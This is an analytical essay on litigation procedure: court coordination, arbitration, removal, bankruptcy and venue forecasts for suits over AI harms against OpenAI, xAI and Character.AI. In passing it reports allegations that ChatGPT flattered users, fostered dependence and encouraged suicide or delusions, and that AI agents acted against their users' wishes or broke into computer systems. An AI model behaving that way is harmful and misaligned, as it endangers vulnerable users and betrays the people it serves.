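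The lawyers have an obvious reason to want a state judge and jury, but they may also have been following the lead of an earlier case in San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI there on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Raines are Californians, so San Francisco was an ordinary place for them to sue.

Suing in California is risky for the out-of-state families because a California judge may still apply the law of the place where the user died. Four of the November suits claim negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness, and they rely on California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If the judge decides that Georgia law governs Amaurie Lacey's death, his father may have to find a comparable Georgia statute to support the claim.

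### Inside JCCP 5431

Eight days after filing the seven suits, the lawyers petitioned the Judicial Council to coordinate them with the Raine case before one judge. They emphasized how similar the eight cases were. All involved GPT-4o and harm that began in or after April 2025. All blamed the same design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details, a tendency to flatter users and affirm their emotions, and a humanlike manner that encouraged dependence. Five cases concerned suicides of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the users survived what the petition calls AI-related delusional disorder.

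The claims were also nearly uniform. Each suit alleged strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, and unfair business practices. The lawyers estimated that they would need to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They wanted to question each witness only once, and warned that separate judges would almost inevitably issue inconsistent rulings.

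Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. By then, other plaintiffs had filed similar suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12 cases from four counties.

| County where the plaintiff sued | Cases |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles | *Fox* (over Ceccanti's death), *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Gray* |
| San Francisco | *Raine*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *First County Bank* |
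| San Diego | *DeCruise* |
| Alameda | *Jacquez* |

Murphy left out a thirteenth case, *Knowlton*, because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice. He recommended San Francisco as the site, so the seven plaintiffs who had picked other counties lost their choice of venue. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that the Judicial Council adopted the recommendation. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported the coordination of an initial batch of only 10 cases.

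OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her.

Murphy recorded the opposition without giving reasons for it, but the effects of the order suggest two. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over, and barred discovery motions and challenges to the complaints in the meantime. OpenAI already had a motion for a stay set for a hearing on February 19, which Murphy took off the calendar as moot. A pause sets back most the family whose case is furthest ahead, and the Raines had sued ten weeks before anyone else on the list.

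Coordination could also change who runs the litigation. The law firm Edelson represents the Raines and the bank, and competing firms wrote the petition. Tech Justice Law had helped prepare the Raine complaint before leaving the case. If the coordination judge appointed lead lawyers, a firm that controlled its own case might have had to follow another firm's strategy.

OpenAI's support is easier to explain. It would have to produce its engineers and documents only once, and it would avoid having one unfavorable ruling out of a dozen determine what the other cases settle for. In exchange, it accepted the risk described in the previous section.

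The choice of site also determined which appeals court would review that judge's rulings. Murphy designated California's First Appellate District, in San Francisco. Its published decisions bind every trial court in the state unless another appellate district disagrees. An appeal could therefore produce a rule that other judges must follow, which *Garcia* never did.

Such a rule would matter, for example, in deciding whether ChatGPT is a product, because trial judges had already disagreed about similar technology. Conway had accepted a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, and Gonzalez Rogers and Kuhl had split over social media platforms. Kuhl's decision that platforms are not products comes from the same state court system, but it does not bind a judge in San Francisco.

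*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court on October 14, 2026, and that Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen suits against the company in California's state courts. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the new cases and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of what his father called "a few conversations with ChatGPT". Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis, from which they are recovering.

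Adding the four October suits and *Knowlton* to Murphy's list gives at least 17 suits against OpenAI in California's state courts. That is far fewer than the more than 3,000 cases in the social media JCCP, but if the number grows, the proceeding could eventually be moved to federal court. The November petition asked for one judge to manage "both pretrial and trial phases", and in *Corber v. Xanodyne* (2014), the Ninth Circuit treated similar language in California coordination petitions as a proposal for a joint trial. The mass-action rule applies only when there are at least 100 plaintiffs, so the wording was harmless with eight families, but lawyers would have to word their requests more carefully if the total reached 100.

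### Victims who never used the chatbot

Suzanne Adams's estate is unusual among the San Francisco plaintiffs because Adams was not the one using ChatGPT. Other suits over harm to third parties are in federal court. Families of victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, sued OpenAI in Florida. They allege that the accused gunman used ChatGPT to prepare.

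Victims and families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued in Northern California over a mass shooting in the town in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 because of violent conversations, but did not tell the Canadian police. Edelson, which represents Tumbler Ridge families, also says it filed the first case alleging that AI helped design a mass casualty event.

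Choice of court could matter more for people attacked by a chatbot user than for users themselves. These plaintiffs have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, and states disagree about when someone must protect a stranger from a third person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt that duty in 1991. Neither decision settles the question for AI companies, which are not therapists, but a lawyer arguing that OpenAI should have called the police has more favorable precedent in California than in Florida.

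The Canadian families face an obstacle that the Florida families do not. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's, so OpenAI could ask the judge to send the dispute to British Columbia. OpenAI would have to argue that its home city is an inconvenient place to defend itself, even though the employees who decided not to call the police probably work there. The families have a strong reason to resist, since Canada's supreme court caps damages for pain and suffering.

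If the Tumbler Ridge families had filed in San Francisco's state court, any party could have asked to add their cases to JCCP 5431. In federal court the cases stay separate, and a different judge will decide what OpenAI owed the families.

One recent suit does not depend on a particular victim. In November 2026, nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other developers, claiming that the companies are knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic for humanity (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026). Suits over a future danger do better in some court systems than in others, because a federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered an injury or is about to, while some states let groups sue on the public's behalf.

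### The Grok image suits

The suits against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, concern images rather than conversations. In late December 2025, xAI released a feature for altering images and videos. Users of the social network X soon found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request, and they produced millions of sexual images without the subjects' consent, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

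Women shown in deepfake images filed a proposed class action against X.AI, the maker of Grok, in the Northern District of California in January 2026. The case is before Judge P. Casey Pitts, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). The judge refused X.AI's request to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge also let the women sue under pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation seemed reasonable.

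Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, had less success in New York. She alleges that Grok produced nude pictures of her, some from photographs taken when she was a child. xAI removed the case to federal court. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that the judge asked why the case should not go to Texas and refused to order immediate restrictions on the company. The judge later ordered the transfer. In July, the judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked the Second Circuit to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

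xAI also sued St. Clair in federal court in Texas. It argues that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, as described in Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. So two federal judges gave xAI opposite answers to the same request, about the same feature of the same chatbot. This isn't clean evidence of venue variance, because the facts may differ. A judge can hold someone who accepted the terms to the court they name, but it is harder to do that to a woman whose picture a stranger uploaded.

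Suits over images of children are spread more widely. Dupré describes a case brought by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which abusers had used a victim's yearbook and homecoming photographs. Huo (2026) reported in July that new plaintiffs had joined a class action against xAI and Stability AI, which makes image-generating software (*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Another proposed class action, in California federal court, alleges that xAI reuses the abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

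By August, two prominent plaintiffs' firms were asking to lead the abuse-image litigation in San Jose (O'Brien, 2026, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). A third, Potts Law Firm, was filing elsewhere. That month it announced its fourth suit against xAI, in the Western District of Arkansas on behalf of a 16-year-old boy (Potts Law Firm, 2026). In July it had announced a suit for a family whose child's case is connected to a criminal investigation of a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas (Potts Law Firm, 2026).

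xAI has tried to place the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make abuse material, its first suit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. If that succeeds, it could help xAI argue to other courts that the person who typed the request caused the harm, though a jury can blame both.

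Virginia and Oregon joined the litigation in November by suing SpaceX. Their attorneys general say the company misled consumers about Grok's safety and weakened its safeguards to attract users. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state suits against SpaceX.

### The request for a federal MDL

Suits over AI harm have been filed in several federal districts, and Potts Law Firm (2026) announced on October 5 that it had asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (JPML) to consolidate "Nationwide Artificial Intelligence Litigation" before a single judge. That phrase could cover suits against many developers, but the AI suits Potts had announced over the summer were against xAI, so the request most likely centers on the Grok images.

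The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation had not published a decision by late November. Its *Panel Orders* (2026) listed five requests for new MDLs from its September session, none about AI harm. The panel held its next session in New Orleans on December 3, according to its *Hearing Information* (2026), and it usually rules within a few weeks of a hearing. A Potts lawyer was due to speak about the Grok litigation at a conference there the day before, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Annika K. Martin to Speak at Upcoming HarrisMartin MDL Conference* (2026). The other speakers included a partner at Lieff Cabraser, which has its own class action against xAI.

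The scope of the MDL request matters as much as whether the panel grants it. An MDL limited to Grok would be conventional, since the cases share one main defendant and concern the same feature. The two groups of lawyers would then probably argue over the district, and San Jose and western Arkansas are obvious candidates. An MDL for AI harm in general would combine suits over suicides, shootings and faked photographs, and would put rival companies in front of one judge. The panel has often been reluctant to combine cases against competing manufacturers, because the companies do not want to share trade secrets and each product raises its own factual questions. But it did combine the social media cases, where the plaintiffs made much the same complaint about every platform.

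The panel's decision will affect only federal cases, so the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco and the states' suits against OpenAI would stay where they are.

### Nine states, nine courts

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight had coordinated their suits, share the same outside lawyers, and used large identical passages. But each attorney general sued separately, in their own state's courts.

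Five of the eight states filed in the county that contains the state capital. Arkansas sued in Faulkner County, Nebraska in Buffalo County and West Virginia in Mason County. The county determines the local judges and jurors, so each state was choosing a venue even though it stayed within its own courts.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe and trustworthy when it knew otherwise. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They argue that the company kept up a false appearance of caution through, for instance, its nonprofit origins, a broken pledge of computing power for safety research, and an app rating for ages 12 and up. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some claims concern AI agents that acted against their users'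 wishes or broke into computer systems, and Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents.

Framing the case as deception avoids much of the difficulty the families face. A mother in San Francisco must show that ChatGPT caused her son's death, which will require expert testimony that the judge accepts. An attorney general suing under a consumer protection law can usually seek a penalty for each misleading statement without proving that it injured anyone. But the total penalty then depends heavily on the judge, as it would have in the Meta case.

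The states sued OpenAI separately, whereas many of them had sued Meta jointly before one federal judge. Because of the *Hood* decision, OpenAI cannot remove the new suits to federal court as mass actions. Its best argument for removal may be that the claims about children's data depend on the federal children's privacy law. If that argument fails, the cases will stay with nine judges in nine separate court systems, and no procedure can combine them.

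The eight October suits could become better evidence about venue variance than Zantac was, because the plaintiffs and experts in Zantac differed between the courts. The October suits share a defendant, lawyers, a filing date and much of their text. If one judge dismisses the deception claim and another sends it to a jury, the quality of the lawyering will therefore not explain the difference, though the states' consumer protection statutes might. The most informative comparisons will involve points where the statutes use similar wording, and early rulings, made before the judges have read one another's opinions. A joint settlement like Meta's would end the comparison before any of the cases reached trial.

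## How can AI developers influence which court decides?

Before anyone sues, a developer can influence which court decides by including a clause in its terms of service that specifies where disputes will be heard. Once sued, it can try to move the case to another court. If its finances are bad enough, it can file for bankruptcy, which stops all private suits at once. It can also settle a case before an unfavorable ruling becomes binding precedent.

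### Clauses in the terms of service

Most consumer terms send disputes either to the courts of the company's home county or to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI required "final and binding arbitration" unless a user opted out within 30 days, and Character.AI also required arbitration. Google required disputes to be resolved "exclusively in the federal or state courts of Santa Clara County", where it has its headquarters. Anthropic named the courts of San Francisco. Companies revise these terms often, so where a case is heard can depend on which version the user accepted.

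An arbitration clause is much worse for an injured user than a clause requiring suits in the developer's home courts. Arbitration is usually private, the decision does not bind anyone else, and there is almost no right to appeal. A clause naming San Francisco's courts still allows the user a public trial, usually with a jury, and many of the ChatGPT plaintiffs chose to sue there anyway.

Either kind of clause depends on the user's agreement, and many people suing over chatbots can argue that they never agreed. Children are the clearest example. In most states, someone who makes a contract as a minor can cancel it before reaching adulthood or within a reasonable time afterward. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a worker had signed an arbitration agreement at 16 and sued her employer after turning 18. A California appeals court held that her lawsuit had canceled the agreement.

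Other courts leave that question to the arbitrator. An Illinois girl who had opened a Snapchat account at 11 sued Snap over its collection of facial data and argued that she was too young to agree to its terms. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, sent the case to arbitration. It reasoned that a child's contract is valid until the child cancels it, so the arbitrator should decide whether she could cancel this one. A teenager making the same argument could therefore stay in court in California but be sent to arbitration in Illinois.

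States also disagree on whether a person's arbitration agreement binds their relatives after the person dies. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that a worker's agreement bound his family because their claim derived from his. Ohio's supreme court held in *Peters v. Columbus Steel Castings* (2007) that a man's agreement did not bind his relatives to arbitrate their own wrongful-death claim, although it still covered the claim for what he suffered before he died. If the Ohio user in the first section's example had died after accepting an arbitration clause, the family might have to pursue the wrongful-death claim in court and the other claim in arbitration.

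People who never used the product have the strongest argument against being bound by its terms. Suzanne Adams, the Tumbler Ridge victims and the women in the Grok images did not need to accept any terms to be harmed. A 2022 federal law may also help some users, since it lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault refuse an arbitration clause they accepted earlier. Families who say a chatbot drew a child into sexual conversations could try to rely on it, though it is unclear whether the law covers harassment by software.

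Character.AI and Google settled the first cases brought by families before an appeals court could decide how these rules apply to a chatbot. Coordination of the ChatGPT suits in February 2026 paused them, which also postponed any dispute over arbitration.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a proposed class action by ChatGPT users who say that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California denied Microsoft's request to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim.

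An AI company's partners and investors will often find it harder to compel arbitration than the company would, because they are usually not parties to its contract with users. A non-party can enforce the contract's arbitration clause only in limited circumstances, such as when the claims depend on the contract's terms. In *Kramer v. Toyota* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to let Toyota enforce arbitration clauses in contracts that car buyers had signed with dealers. Google would face the same problem if it tried to compel arbitration under Character.AI's terms, unless those terms gave it the right to do so.

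### When thousands of users ask for arbitration

Arbitration clauses usually ban class actions because companies expect few people to arbitrate a small claim alone. Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by signing up thousands of clients and filing all their individual claims at once. This tactic, called mass arbitration, works because consumer and employment arbitration rules make the company pay most of the fees.

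An arbitration clause can be expensive for a company when thousands of people file claims at once. In 2020, Judge Alsup, who later heard the Anthropic copyright case, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate 5,010 couriers' claims. At $1,900 each, the company's fees came to about $9.5 million before anyone had considered the merits. DoorDash had asked to wait for a class settlement instead, and Alsup wrote, "This hypocrisy will not be blessed, at least by this order." Amazon received about 75,000 arbitration demands from customers who said its Alexa voice assistant had recorded them without permission. In 2021 it removed arbitration from its terms, leaving disputes to the courts.

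OpenAI's 2025 terms were written to avoid that outcome. When 25 or more people with similar claims and the same lawyers filed within 90 days of one another, the terms grouped their claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If 5,000 users filed, their claims would form 100 batches, and at DoorDash's rate the filing fees would fall from $9.5 million to $190,000.

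Courts do not always accept such rules. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's mass arbitration procedure, partly because rulings in a few test cases would have bound customers who had no chance to take part in them. That objection applies less to OpenAI's batches, because each claimant belongs to the batch in which their claim is decided.

Mass arbitration is a much bigger threat to AI developers in privacy and subscription disputes than in injury cases. If 5,000 subscribers each claimed a few hundred dollars over their data, the arbitration fees could exceed the total claimed. The California list has fewer than 20 death and injury suits, so fees hardly matter there, and arbitration would mainly help the company keep the evidence and the result private.

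### Moving a case after it begins

Snap removal, in which a company moves a case to federal court before the plaintiff has served it, can decide the case. Patients who blamed the blood thinner Eliquis for serious bleeding sued its makers, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer, in Delaware state court. The companies removed the suits before service, and an MDL judge in New York then dismissed them as preempted by federal drug law. In *Gibbons v. Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2019), the Second Circuit approved both the early removal and the dismissal. If the plaintiffs had served the companies first, a Delaware state judge would have ruled on preemption.

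A company can also remove a case to federal court too early. Dexcom removed suits over its glucose monitors after plaintiffs had submitted them electronically to a San Diego court but before the clerk had formally filed them. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024) that those removals had no effect because no state case yet existed. It did not settle whether a California company can remove a case after filing but before service, which is the question OpenAI would face.

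A plaintiff's lawyer can usually defeat early removal by serving the company within hours of filing. The 12 ChatGPT cases that Judge Murphy coordinated were still in state court, so OpenAI had either not tried it or not succeeded.

In federal court, a forum clause greatly strengthens a request to transfer a case to another district. In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases and give no weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. The *Van Dusen* rule, under which the original court's choice-of-law rules follow a transferred case, also stops applying, so the new court uses its own state's rules. If a New Yorker who accepted xAI's terms sues in New York and the judge transfers the case to Texas under those terms, the Texas judge would apply Texas choice-of-law rules, and the plaintiff could lose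 favorable law as well as the chosen court.

When the better court is in another country, a federal judge cannot transfer the case and has to dismiss it. *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the leading decision, shows how much both sides can do to pick a court. A plane built in Pennsylvania crashed in Scotland in 1976 and killed the six Scots aboard. Gaynell Reyno, who worked for the lawyer bringing the case, became the estates' representative and sued in a California state court. She admitted she wanted American law because it was more generous than Scotland's. The manufacturers removed the suit to federal court, had it transferred to Pennsylvania, and then had it dismissed so that the families would have to sue in Scotland.

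The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, holding that less favorable law abroad should normally carry little weight unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering therefore probably wouldn't be enough to keep the Tumbler Ridge suits in California.

California's state courts allow the same request. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the state's supreme court halted suits over California-made heart valves because the patients had lived in Norway and Sweden and received the valves there. Allan Brooks, the Ontario man whose suit is part of the ChatGPT proceeding, could face that argument. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to make, because the company supported bringing the cases together in San Francisco.

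### Bankruptcy

A bankruptcy filing is the most powerful way to change courts, because it takes effect without a judge's permission. An automatic stay immediately halts private lawsuits against the company, and people with claims must then seek payment through the bankruptcy court. Federal law lets the company file in its state of incorporation, in the district where it has its main office or assets, or in any district where an affiliate already has a case.

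People with injury claims keep their right to a jury trial. A federal district judge decides whether the trial takes place where the bankruptcy is pending or where the claim arose. Few such trials happen, because a typical plan pays people from a fund according to a schedule.

Johnson & Johnson tried to use this system to end tens of thousands of suits claiming that its talcum powder caused cancer. The parent company never filed for bankruptcy. In October 2021 it used a Texas law to split a subsidiary in two and gave the talc liability to one half. That half became a North Carolina company and filed for bankruptcy there two days later.

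| Filed | Court | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | North Carolina, then moved to New Jersey | In January 2023 the Third Circuit ordered dismissal because the subsidiary was not in financial distress |
| April 2023 | New Jersey | The bankruptcy judge dismissed it in July 2023 for the same reason |
| September 2024 | Houston, Texas | In March 2025 the judge rejected the roughly $9 billion plan, citing flawed voting and overly broad releases |

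The second filing came about two hours after the first was dismissed. The third used a different subsidiary in a different court, where the Third Circuit's ruling was not binding. After losing in Houston, Johnson & Johnson said it would fight the claims in ordinary courts, including the New Jersey MDL. Even so, the first two bankruptcies had kept nearly all talc trials on hold for most of two years, and some of the plaintiffs died during that time.

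The Third Circuit's reasoning would make it hard for a rich AI developer to copy the tactic in Delaware or New Jersey. Johnson & Johnson had promised its subsidiary tens of billions of dollars in funding, so the subsidiary could not plausibly claim to be in financial trouble.

### Character.AI in Delaware

Character Technologies had a much stronger case that it was in trouble when it filed for Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating, on October 12, 2026. It filed in Delaware, although it is based in Redwood City, California. In a sworn declaration, chief executive Colin Adams blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and potential investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

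The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the declaration, first reported by 404 Media. From January through August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, while its subscription revenue had never exceeded $2.8 million a month. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Still, a company that needs new investors every year can fail because investors fear lawsuits, even if it could have afforded the lawyers.

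The company announced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims. The Third Circuit interpreted that phrase broadly in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), holding that the buyer of an airline's assets did not inherit its employees' discrimination claims, which had to be paid, if at all, from the sale money. A family whose child was harmed on Character.AI in 2025 would therefore probably be unable to sue the app's new owner, though someone harmed by the app after the sale could.

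*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the bidder's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm that Character.ai named only because the judge required it. Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, eight weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

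That may leave little for injured people. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two sales would bring in about $44.7 million. The company entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injury claims usually rank with ordinary unsecured debts. If $15 million remained and unsecured creditors were owed $60 million, each would get 25 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $2 million claim would receive $500,000. Liability insurance could add to that.

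The families who settled in January 2026 are in a better position if they were paid before October. Any who were still owed money would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. For people who have not yet sued, the main danger is missing the court's deadline for claims. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to attorneys general, 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belong to minors. Many of those users' parents may not know they have a claim to file.

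The states have had little more success than private claimants in shaping the sale. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's form of sale contract included none of them. At a hearing on October 30, the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. The states did gain a promise from the company that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. States can also keep enforcing their consumer protection laws despite the automatic stay, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

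The stay protects Character Technologies but normally not its co-defendants, so Google remains exposed. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Judge Conway kept Google in *Garcia*, so future plaintiffs have a solvent defendant to pursue if they can prove it shares the blame.

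### Settling before a ruling

A company can influence future cases by settling the present one, without moving it to another court. Marc Galanter, a law professor, described this strategy in 1974. A company that expects hundreds of suits can give up money in one to get better rules for the rest, while someone injured once wants the best result in a single case.

Suppose a developer faces ten suits that raise the same unsettled question, and the strength of the facts affects how judges answer it. Plaintiffs have a 70 percent chance of winning on that question in five of the suits and a 20 percent chance in the other five. If all ten go to a ruling, plaintiffs would win four or five on average. If the developer settles the five stronger suits first, plaintiffs would win only one of the remaining five on average. The next plaintiff with a strong case would then face mostly opinions that favor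 the developer.

Plaintiffs' lawyers also select cases, and they try to bring the most sympathetic ones first, as they did with the Raines. A family that cares more about a public ruling than money can refuse to settle, but few can afford to turn down a large offer and wait years for an appeal. Nonprofit groups and attorneys general are harder to persuade with money, but they settle too, as most states did with Meta.

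Parties can also settle after a ruling and ask an appeals court to erase the decision as part of the deal, though the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that federal courts should normally refuse. California's supreme court endorsed such reversals in *Neary v. Regents of the University of California* (1992), but the legislature restricted them in 1999, and judges must now consider the effect on the public and on people outside the case.

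Developers can also try to weaken a California precedent without settling, because anyone may ask the state's supreme court to "depublish" an appeals court opinion. Depublication leaves the result in place but generally prevents other litigants from citing the opinion. If the appeals court in San Francisco held that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could request depublication while continuing to fight the case.

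## Where are future AI harm suits likely to gather?

Most people who blame a chatbot for harm will probably keep suing in San Francisco, and most states will probably keep suing in their own courts. Suits over other kinds of harm are likely to follow different patterns. For example, people hurt in a driverless car crash are likely to sue near the crash, where the witnesses and police report are, and investors who say a developer lied about safety can usually sue only in federal court.

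### A simple model of the choice

A plaintiff's lawyer starts with the courts that have power over the developer. For each one, the lawyer can multiply the chance of success by the expected award, reduce the result for delay, and subtract the cost of the case:

value = (chance of success × expected award) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* − cost

Here *t* is the number of years until payment and *r* is the yearly rate at which the client discounts future payments. The lawyer files where the value is highest. The numbers in the following example are invented.

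| | Slower court | Quicker court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Expected award after a win | $4 million | $3 million |
| Years until payment | 6 | 2 |
| Cost, paid at the start | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Value if delay did not matter | $1,600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Value at 10% a year | $729,000 | $840,000 |
| Value at 5% a year | $1,092,000 | $961,000 |

Discounted at 10 percent a year, the slower court's payment is worth less than the faster court's, although it is a third larger. It would be worth more only if it arrived within about five years. At 5 percent, the slower court's payment is worth more, so a family with urgent bills and a law firm with plenty of cash could rank the same two courts differently.

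Nobody knows the true chance of success or the likely award in a chatbot case. The best estimate from ordinary federal suits, by Clermont and Eisenberg, is that plaintiffs' chance of winning drops by about ten percentage points after a transfer. On a $3 million award, that would reduce the expected recovery by $300,000 before any discount for delay. This is enough to reverse a close comparison between venues but not to offset a large gap in damages.

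The formula also leaves out two things lawyers care about. The first court may not keep the case, so a suit that OpenAI can remove from an Ohio county court to federal court is worth roughly what it would be worth if filed there. A firm with a hundred similar clients also has to consider how a bad ruling in one case would affect the others.

### Forecasts by type of harm

These forecasts cover suits filed against American developers in 2027 and 2028. The numbers needed for the formula don't exist, so the percentages are judgments based on the filings so far and the jurisdiction rules.

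| Harm | Likely court | Main reason | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm or delusions after chatbot use | State court in San Francisco | OpenAI usually can't remove the cases, and the coordinated ChatGPT suits are there | 80% | Families file most new suits against OpenAI elsewhere |
| Violence against third parties | Federal court in San Francisco | The largest group of suits is there, and so are the employees who decided not to call the police | 65% | A judge sends the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada, or most new victims sue where the attack happened |
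| AI agents breaking into outside systems | Federal court in Northern California | The main hacking statute is federal, and the developers' home courts certainly have power over them | 60% | Hacked organizations sue mainly where their computers are |
| Generated sexual images | Federal court in Northern California | The first class actions are there | 55% | The federal panel picks another district, or judges send most cases to Texas under xAI's terms |
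| Medical advice | California state court | The same home-state advantage as in self-harm suits | 60% | Patients sue mainly at home, perhaps because they also sue a local doctor |
| Driverless vehicles | The state where the crash happened | Witnesses, police and local traffic law are there | 80% | One court collects more than a quarter of the injury suits |
| One event with many deaths | One federal judge | Federal law makes it easy to leave state court | 85% | Suits are still going ahead in several state courts a year later |
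| Investor suits over safety claims | Federal court in the developer's home district | Only federal courts hear most fraud claims, and investors rarely sue away from the company's home | 85% | Investors file most suits in other districts |

The forecast that self-harm suits will gather in California state court is among the safest because plaintiffs from far away keep filing there. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother who sued in California state court over her daughter's death.

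There is much less evidence on medical advice. A Florida pastor also sued OpenAI in California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He says ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. California limits pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases, but the limit protects licensed health care providers. OpenAI would have trouble claiming it after arguing in the Tumbler Ridge cases that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

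Victims of violence have sued in both state and federal court, sometimes over the same event. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, lists a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate is suing in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause what appears to be the Soelberg case because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A state jury and a federal jury could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same conversations.

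By November, a single federal judge had 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The model doesn't readily explain why the victims chose federal court, since the home-state defendant rule would probably have kept OpenAI from moving state-court suits to federal court. One possible reason is that their American law firm, Edelson, had opposed the coordinated state proceeding and wanted to keep control of its cases.

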